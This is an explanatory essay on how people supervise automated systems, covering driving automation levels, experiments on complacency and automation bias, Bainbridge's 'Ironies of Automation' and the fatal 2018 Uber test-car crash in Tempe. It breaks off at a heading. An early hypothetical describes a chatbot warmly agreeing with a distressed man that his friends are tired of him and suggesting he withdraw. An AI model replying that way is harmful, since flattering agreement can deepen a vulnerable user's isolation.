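# Human oversight failures in automated driving and mental-health chatbots, and who answers for them

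## What it means to supervise an automated system

Human oversight means that a person watches an automated system and can correct or stop it. Engineers and regulators rely on it where a machine does most of a job well and some of it badly, such as on flight decks, in chemical plants and in welfare offices. For most of its history, the overseer was a trained employee who worked limited shifts. Members of the public now do comparable work when they use cars that steer themselves or turn to chatbots for emotional support.

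In a hypothetical case, a driver is going home on a motorway at night with her car's hands-free mode on. The car has kept its lane and its distance for forty minutes, as it has on every trip this year, and she is changing the destination on the centre screen. The car ahead swerves into the next lane to avoid a stopped vehicle without lights, and her own car does not brake. She was responsible for noticing the stopped vehicle, as stated in the owner's manual.

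Suppose a man who has slept badly for a week writes to a chatbot at three in the morning that his friends are tired of him. The chatbot agrees, in a warm and well-phrased reply, and suggests that he might stop contacting them for a while. This is bad advice for someone who is already withdrawing from other people. Usually nobody at the company reads such an exchange while it is happening, so only the man himself can notice the problem, and at that hour he is a poor judge of it.

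### Levels of driving automation

Automated driving, at least, has an agreed vocabulary. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an international engineers' body, sorts driving automation into six levels by who performs the driving task and who steps in when the automation fails.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
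|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives and watches the road |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives, until it can no longer operate | Stays available and takes over on request |
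| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives within a limited service area | Rides |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

The important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout that reproduces the wording of SAE's chart, users at Level 2 and below are driving even with their feet off the pedals and their hands off the wheel, while users at Level 3 and above are not, even in the driver's seat.

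Two points in the SAE standard matter for any argument about blame. First, a level applies to the feature running at a given moment, not to the car, so one vehicle can pass through several levels on a single trip. Second, a "role" is what a person is supposed to do under the system's design, and the standard does not claim that the person will do it. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

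The gap between what drivers do and what they are responsible for is widest at Level 2. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, describes the driver's role at Levels 0, 1 and 2 in the same words, "You drive, you monitor," even though the driver has less to do at each level. Ford's BlueCruise, a typical Level 2 system, combines adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, with lane centring, which steers. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the driver must still supervise constantly, spot hazards and take over when the automation fails. Ford's manual warns that the system "does not relieve you of your responsibility to drive with due care and attention."

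In an ordinary car, a driver hardly has to decide to watch the road, because she cannot steer without looking. Partial automation takes over the small steering and pedal corrections, which removes that reason to look. Watching the road becomes a separate task, and it almost never requires her to do anything.

For now, carmakers are settling into this awkward middle stage. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its eyes-off Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, that Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with its S-Class and EQS, and that Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. The systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Liability also affects the decision. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable at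 Level 3 and above, while the driver remains responsible when using hands-free Level 2. This oversimplifies the law, but it is a plausible account of carmakers' commercial incentives, and it means that more drivers will spend more time supervising.

### Three kinds of chatbot

No scale comparable to SAE's exists for mental-health chatbots, and the label covers products with very different origins.

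Some developers build chatbots for therapy or self-help. Two well-known examples, Woebot and Wysa, drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts. Many such chatbots began with scripted replies, which a clinician or writer composed in advance and the software chose among. A scripted reply can fit the moment badly, but somebody has read it before the user does, which is no longer true once a language model composes the replies.

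Companion chatbots offer a character to talk to. On Character.AI, people talk with personas, many written by other users, while Replika offers a single companion for a relationship that continues over months. People use these chatbots for company or play. If distress comes up, it does so later, when the user may already feel attached to the character.

People ask general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT about tax, cooking and code, and also tell them about their marriages and panic attacks. Emotional support is one use among thousands, and it takes place in the same chat window as the others, so nothing in the setting changes to show users that the stakes have risen.

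A maker of a therapy product can hardly deny that vulnerable people will use it, but the maker of a general assistant can reply that it never offered therapy. The dispute is then about whether it should have foreseen the use. The three can look much alike to users because each returns fluent and sympathetic text.

### Complacency, bias, overreliance and calibrated trust

Researchers who studied pilots and plant operators have named the ways supervision goes wrong. People often use the names interchangeably, though their meanings differ.

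*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than the task requires, usually after it has worked well for some time. Parents, for example, stop checking that a baby monitor's light is on once it has worked for months. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to situations where a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The word "complacency" is a little unfair in suggesting laziness, since the person's attention has often gone to something useful.

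*Automation bias* means relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. For example, a driver might follow his satnav past a sign saying the road is closed. He may be wide awake and looking straight at the satnav, but he fails to weigh its directions against the sign.

*Overreliance*, the wider term, means depending on a system for more than it can do. A hiker whose only map for a two-day trip is on a phone with one day of battery is overreliant, even if she studies the screen carefully. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call overreliance "misuse" and list monitoring failures and biased decisions among its results. Their term does not imply bad faith. It also differs from the legal term "foreseeable misuse", which means use that goes against the instructions but that the maker could have expected and designed for.

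*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the system can actually do. Someone who uses a weather app to plan this afternoon, but not a wedding three weeks away, has calibrated trust in the app. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in the journal *Human Factors*, gives the fullest statement of the idea. Trust that exceeds a system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Both do damage. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

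Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, large changes in a system's capability barely change the user's trust. *Functional specificity* is the degree to which a person trusts each function separately. A driver may have good reason to trust her car to stay in its lane and much less reason to trust it to see a stopped lorry. If she has only a general feeling that the car is good, she will misjudge one of them. Resolution is difficult with chatbots because a harmful reply can be written in the same calm, considerate prose as a sound one, which leaves the reader little basis for telling them apart.

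Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. The distinction is useful when investigators reconstruct a crash, because they can learn from a car's data where a driver looked but not what she believed. In the fatal crash in San Antonio in 2024, NTSB found that the BlueCruise driver had shown "overreliance on automation", which it explained as excess dependence and a failure to monitor properly. This explanation describes the driver's conduct, which the evidence can support, rather than her or his beliefs.

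### Where a human can stand

"A human in the loop" can mean several arrangements, and they fail differently.

A person can supervise an automated system by operating it, choosing when to use it and for what. They can approve each output, as a caseworker does when signing off a recommendation before it takes effect. They can watch the system as it acts, with the power to intervene, as do Level 2 drivers and the safety operators paid by companies to sit in self-driving test cars. Or they can review its work afterwards by reading crash reports or a sample of chatbot conversations. One person may have more than one of these roles, as a Level 2 driver does by both operating the car and watching it.

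These positions differ in what happens if the person does nothing. An output that needs her approval does not take effect, but if she is only monitoring the system, an error goes through unless she stops it in time. Someone who reviews outputs afterward may find that the harm has already occurred, and can then at most protect the next person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), concentrates on real-time oversight because it is the last point at which a human can step in before an output takes effect.

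Approval is on paper the safest of the four, but EDPS describes how it can become a formality. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. EDPS argues that when people accept an output chiefly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. What the law should require of an overseer beyond a signature is a separate, disputed question.

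The man writing at three in the morning fits none of these positions well. A chatbot's user is usually the person at risk, not an appointed overseer. He operates the system by typing, but he has no training in recognising bad therapeutic advice and no independent way to check it. Unless the company appoints someone else to supervise, such as a clinician who reads conversations that software has flagged, nobody does.

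### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why monitoring is a bad job to give a person. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and similar process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer leaves them whatever he cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary set of tasks that comes down to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

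Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After long enough spent only watching, the expert may perform like the novice. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. Because he takes over when something unusual is happening, he needs more skill and a lighter workload than average but has neither.

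Bainbridge argues that monitoring an automated system is close to hopeless. Citing vigilance research from around 1950, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. Managers can require the operator to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

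The more serious irony Bainbridge describes is that the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check its decisions. He cannot follow them in real time, so he can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate to the problem in the first place, it is unclear why his opinion should prevail. Bainbridge concludes that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task."

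The half-hour limit and the missing picture of the situation apply to driving with little change, but drivers have less time to respond. Some of Bainbridge's plant operators had minutes to work out what was happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought human take-over unsuitable and called for a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process. A stationary vehicle in a motorway lane presents this kind of fast failure. Her point about judgement applies less well to driving, since most drivers can recognise a stopped car if they are looking. It applies better to a chatbot user, who may have turned to the machine because he no longer trusts his own view of things, even though that view is the only check on what it tells him.

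Bainbridge's remedies kept humans in the system. She wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until recovery is impossible. She also wanted operators to control the system by hand during every shift if possible, and otherwise to practise on simulators, though she admitted that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to her paper, argues that her successors too often treat human variability as a liability to control, even though the usual safety measures would rarely work without people who adapt.

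Her "final irony" is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training the people who stand by. Companies that run driverless vehicles have begun to face this problem. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, has published voluntary guidance on training, qualifying and periodically retraining the remote assistants who support Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. The guidance applies only to staff, so it doesn't cover people who buy Level 2 cars, who have a harder monitoring job than most remote assistants but receive an owner's manual instead of training.

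## Experiments on automation complacency

Ten years after Bainbridge called monitoring close to hopeless, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured how well people monitor software that does part of their job (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). They presented their results as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Much of the later dispute about complacency concerns how to interpret experiments like theirs.

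### The gauge-watching experiment

Forty people took part in two experiments using a flight simulation on a PC. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the first experiment in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Its 24 participants did three tasks at once, each in its own window. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of the first window, and switched pumps on and off in the second to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, whose needles wavered around the middle of the scale. Occasionally a needle moved away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction.

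Software monitored the gauges. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the needle and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters then told them to concentrate on the circle and the fuel because software would handle the gauges, but warned them that it was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

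For half of the constant-reliability group, the software caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%), and for the other half it caught 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Everyone worked through four half-hour sessions.

The two groups performed about equally well at first, but their performance diverged after about 20 minutes. The variable group was soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the software missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the final session, the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

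Within the constant group, the software's quality made no significant difference to how closely people paid attention. Over 100 minutes, software that missed seven malfunctions in every block left people as inattentive as software that missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found this "somewhat surprising", and it is evidence against the idea that users will learn to distrust a bad system simply by using it.

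The effect also depended on people having other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1993 that people who only had to monitor the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Few real overseers have only one task. A Level 2 driver also follows a route, talks to passengers and adjusts a screen.

### Vigilance, divided attention and learned trust

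One possible explanation is the *vigilance decrement*, the decline in detection when someone watches a long time for a rare signal. If this were the cause, everyone would get worse as a session went on, including people whose only task was to watch the gauges, and people who met seven failures in a block would do better than people who met two, because the signal would be less rare. Neither prediction held. The sessions lasted only half an hour each, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about the third hour of a night drive.

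*Divided attention* fits the single-task result much better. On this account, people have limited attention and give it to the tasks that demand a response. But both groups had the same joystick and fuel pumps, so workload alone cannot explain why one group missed more than the other. If the constant group had simply shifted its attention to tracking and fuel management, it should have done better at them, but the 1992 report found no significant difference.

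*Learned trust* is the idea that people form an expectation of a system from its record and check it less as that expectation settles. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed a version of it from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who wrote of a "premature cognitive commitment," an attitude that forms when a person first meets a device and strengthens each time the device behaves the same way. As this idea predicts, the groups started at the same level and then diverged, and the constant group recovered slowly once the software failed completely. But if trust followed performance at all closely, people should have trusted the 56% software less. A study by Singh, Tiwari and Singh suggests that the level of reliability does matter. They tested 120 non-pilots on a similar simulation and found more complacency when reliability was constant and high.

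The results make most sense if complacency requires both competing tasks, which draw a person's attention away from the machine, and unchanging machine behavior, which gives her no reason to check it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. This makes sense because practice with a machine that usually works repeats the experience that produced the complacency. The review also reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

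Occasionally handing the task back to the person looks more promising. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates the effect on a computer, lists this among the remedies that researchers understand well from experiments, although they lacked a strong theory of why it works. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between manual and automated control every ten minutes and showed no lasting loss of performance when they took a task back. But their supervision was patchy. The experimenters planted small oddities in the automated task, and participants afterwards reported 50% of them for tracking, 40% for the gauges and 25% for fuel management. These figures are rough because the experimenters discouraged participants from looking for the oddities.

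### The dispute over the concept

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a bad explanation. They argued that it substitutes one label for another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no result can refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to describe. The reasoning can easily become circular, as when an investigator says a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, then cites the missed warning as evidence of his complacency. Calling the pilot complacent at an inquest or in court turns a description of what happened into an accusation.

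This criticism applies only partly to the gauge experiment, because the experimenters predicted which group would miss more failures and the result could have gone the other way. But they still inferred complacency from the misses themselves, since they recorded key presses and not where people looked.

Moray and Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that a person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who monitors perfectly will miss some events. To show that a person is complacent, an experimenter must show that the person looked less often than the best available strategy required.

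Suppose, as a made-up example, that two failures occur in ten minutes and each stays visible for ten seconds. Every look at the gauges loses the operator one point on the other tasks, and every missed failure carries a fixed penalty. Someone who looks every 10 seconds loses 60 points on the other tasks but catches both failures. Someone who looks every 20 seconds loses only 30 points but has a 50% chance of catching each failure, so she misses one on average.

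| Looks at the gauges | Number of looks | Failures missed, on average | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 seconds | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Every 20 seconds | 30 | 1 | 50 | 80 |
| Every 40 seconds | 15 | 1.5 | 45 | 90 |
| Never | 0 | 2 | 40 | 100 |

With two failures and a penalty of 20 points per miss, the best strategy is never to look, so a person can miss every failure without being complacent. If the penalty rises to 50 points, the best strategy is to look every 10 seconds, and a person who looks every 40 is watching too little. For *n* failures, a penalty of *M* points per miss and a look every *T* seconds (with *T* at least 10), the expected loss is 600/*T* + *nM*(1 − 10/*T*) points. Looking every 10 seconds is best whenever *nM* is more than 60, which requires a penalty above 30 points with two failures and above about 8.6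 with seven.

The participants in the gauge experiment had no such list of payoffs. The experimenters told them to give all three tasks equal attention during practice, and then to focus on two while supervising the third. Their misses alone are not enough to determine which column of the table applied to them.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides the missing benchmark for a simulation of this kind. In its model, the best strategy for when to look does not depend on how reliable the software is. (The same is true of the example above once the penalty for a miss exceeds 30 points: looking every 10 seconds is best with two failures or with seven.) Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model only partly supported the complacency account. People with constant, highly reliable software did monitor less efficiently than they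 could have, as predicted. But they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them less so.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008. They argued that trust, mental workload and situation awareness do more than rename a failure, because researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, separately from how well a person performs. This argument works well for trust, but less well for complacency when the only evidence is a missed signal. The term "complacency" is safest when it describes where and how often someone looked, compared with what the task required.

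### Following the machine's advice

In the gauge experiment, the software failed by giving no warning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early demonstration of automation bias, by Mosier and colleagues, in which the software gave bad advice. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots with this checklist, 75% did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

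Researchers call this a *commission error*, which means acting on a wrong prompt, whereas an *omission error* means failing to act because no prompt came. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. People in the first group are saving effort, like the complacent gauge-watcher, while those in the second trust the machine more than their own eyes. Making evidence easier to reach should help the first group but do little for the second.

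Automation bias can occur even when people have only one task. In a 2017 review of the medical literature, Lyell and Coiera found it among doctors who only had to read one scan or one heart trace. This seems to contradict the result with the gauges alone, but the difference is probably in how much effort checking takes. People can see at a glance whether a needle has left the middle of its scale, whereas to check software's reading of a mammogram they have to read the mammogram again. Checking a chatbot's advice about a friendship is closer to checking the mammogram reading.

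Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, published between January 2015 and April 2025. Eleven of the experiments concern healthcare. Romeo and Conti use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably, so their conclusions cover both. They compare their findings with a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, who identified a person's general readiness to trust as the strongest driver of automation bias. Goddard and colleagues also found that workload and time pressure make the bias worse, while experience and confidence in one's own judgement reduce it.

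The newer experiments only partly support the point about experience. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI-generated scores. Bond and colleagues (2018) gave 30 physicians automated diagnoses of electrocardiograms. Romeo and Conti report that accuracy fell when the machine was wrong.

| Readers | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
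| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| Other physicians | 86.4% | 27.4% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time when given a wrong score. Novices made more commission errors, in which they followed bad advice. Omission errors, in which radiologists missed something the system had not flagged, were about equally common at every level of experience. Mosier and colleagues had found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more trouble noticing that an AI had missed a target than noticing a false alarm. A driver whose car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle has to catch this harder kind of error.

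Some experiments do not find automation bias. Selten and colleagues (2023) tested 124 police officers and found that they followed recommendations that matched their own judgement and resisted those that did not. Two other teams in the review reached similar conclusions. This is confirmation bias, and it would make people poor overseers of a system that agrees with them. Romeo and Conti respond that people's stated scepticism does not reliably predict their behaviour. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but still relied on it.

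### Explanations and other remedies

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations meant to help users spot a system's bad reasoning often make the system more acceptable to them without making their decisions more accurate. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists heatmaps that showed which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In other experiments, complex explanations added to people's mental load, and very simple ones misled them most when the AI was wrong.

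Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found an exception in experiments with 731 people solving mazes, where explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. An explanation seems to help when it makes checking easier than redoing the work, and to hurt when people assume it means somebody has already checked.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI. In their experiment, 199 people chose substitute ingredients. Some had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion, and some saw it only on request. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them less, which gives a company that markets its product as convenient little reason to adopt them. However, Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that doctors who formed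 a view before seeing the AI's sometimes clung to it, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested warnings with 93 people who were selecting job candidates. Telling participants that the AI could make mistakes led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Stressing that they were responsible for the outcome had no significant effect. The first result seems to conflict with the 2010 review's conclusion that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though people who check more may still miss errors. The second raises doubts about owner's manuals, which rely heavily on telling drivers that they are responsible.

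### Newer systems

The 2025 experiments in Romeo and Conti's review support the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms in brain scans with an AI's help, and its false alarms led some of them to wrong diagnoses, although the diagnoses of the most experienced were the most stable. Küper and colleagues found that trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in how much 223 dermatologists relied on an AI. Tatasciore and Loft gave 160 students feedback meant to calibrate their trust in a system that recommended missions for uncrewed vehicles, but the feedback did not help them spot bad recommendations.

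All five of the review's 2025 experiments used medical classifiers or decision aids for simulated vehicle missions. Participants never checked prose from a language model, so the medical error rates above are at best an indirect guide to what a chatbot user would miss.

A system can also become less reliable without any announcement, for instance after a software update. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid whose reliability dropped. It estimates how large the drop had to be for a participant to have an even chance of reporting a failure. The required drop shrank as the session went on. From the middle of the session onward, however, it was larger for an aid that had started at 90% reliability than for the comparison aid. People appear to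 be more tolerant of a system's later mistakes if it performed well at first.

### From the laboratory to the road and the chat window

Participants in the gauge experiment faced at least two failures every ten minutes, while a car may go for months without a serious one. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could do similar harm with automation between 99% and 100% reliable, but they had not tested this. Their participants had ten minutes of practice, not a year of commuting in which to form habits. They also had ten seconds to respond to each failure, while a driver approaching a stopped lorry may have two or three seconds.

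Real danger might also sharpen attention in a way that losing points in an experiment does not. The little evidence in Romeo and Conti's review suggests otherwise. Sato and colleagues (2020) found that operators in a simulated task trusted a 70%-reliable warning system more when told that more was at stake. However, the operators were not in real danger, so studies that record where drivers look on real roads are better evidence.

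The gap is wider for distress. Researchers can count errors in all these experiments because each has an answer key. A chatbot's reply to a lonely man is harder to mark than a mammogram score, and some of its effects may not appear for weeks. The mental-health experiments in the review do not close this gap, because participants chose antidepressants or judged triage recommendations for other people, whereas chatbot users check advice about themselves.

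## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: a death and one prosecution

Safety operators in self-driving test cars resemble Bainbridge's plant operators more than anyone else who supervises automation on public roads, because they have training, rules and shifts. Rafaela Vasquez, then 44, was doing this job for Uber in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Her car, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking her bicycle across the road.

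The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB describes Uber's system as intended to be Level 4, because Uber wanted it to handle every driving task on mapped routes. But the system was unfinished and someone had to watch it constantly, so Vasquez's job that night was closer to that of a driver using a Level 2 system.

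### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The NTSB reconstructed the approach from the car's data and a camera facing Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | The automated system | Vasquez's gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle | Bottom of the centre console |
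| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Console |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Console |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Console |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Console |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Console |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Console |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round it | Console |
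| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; system detects an emergency and holds off braking | Console, then the road at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alert sounds and system plans a gentle slowdown | Road |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph | Road |

The software used an object's classification to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could also project a path from an object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Herzberg was in the system's view for more than four seconds before it predicted that she would be in the car's way.

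The automated driving system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's training prepared them for this. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During the delay the system rechecked the hazard, and the operator was supposed to take over, although no sound alerted her. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake. If not, it would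 sound an alert and slow gently, but it would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

The delay probably mattered less than the system's failure to predict Herzberg's path in the four seconds before it. The software let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, within that limit, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Even immediate braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 22 metres would have cut the speed only to about 18 mph (√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second), so the system needed to predict her path earlier to stop in time.

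Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down there 34% of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records from a video service show that her account streamed a television show throughout the trip.

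The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet for reporting events. The tablet's data showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with nothing blocking the view. In a police test four days later, an officer could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, though the officer was driving at 5 mph and expected someone to be there.

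### Uber's decisions before the crash

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber set them to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not rank competing commands.

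Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle, with its own system active and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17, where braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing body, ran the scenario on a closed course and also found that the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

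Uber's second decision was to put one operator in each test car instead of two. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded anything unusual on a laptop. The single operator did both jobs, recording events on a simpler dashboard tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. Vasquez had started training for the second seat and switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

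A second person in the car could have seen Herzberg and noticed the operator's phone. The operator would also have found it much harder to watch a television show beside a colleague than alone at night.

Third, Uber filmed its operators, but managers told NTSB that they rarely checked the footage and usually did so after a report of misconduct. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez. Uber had never disciplined her and had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017.

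Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan for the test programme. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. The company's policy booklet did include a rule against phones. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a profile of Vasquez, describes a poster in the garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait." Both the rule and the poster relied on operators' self-discipline, and Uber already had 18 examples of that self-discipline failing.

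### How NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate means to deal with their complacency, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

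The NTSB ranks the operator's failure as the cause and the company's failures as conditions that made it more likely. This ranking does not divide blame, because the NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign fault or liability. US law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Bruce Landsberg, NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the findings but added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable." He applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's managers as well as to Vasquez. According to Landsberg, Uber dropped the second operator because the testing was going well and recording events had become easier. The term is fair, since the managers, too, had stopped checking a system that seemed to work.

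Arizona required very little of Uber before the crash. The governor's 2015 executive order let companies test automated cars without applying for permission. A new order, in force from 1 March 2018, required written statements only for cars with nobody inside, so Uber filed nothing. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had. Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018 that asks companies testing above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a lone operator enhanced training. Officials there said the crash had significantly influenced the guidance.

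### From the crash to the plea

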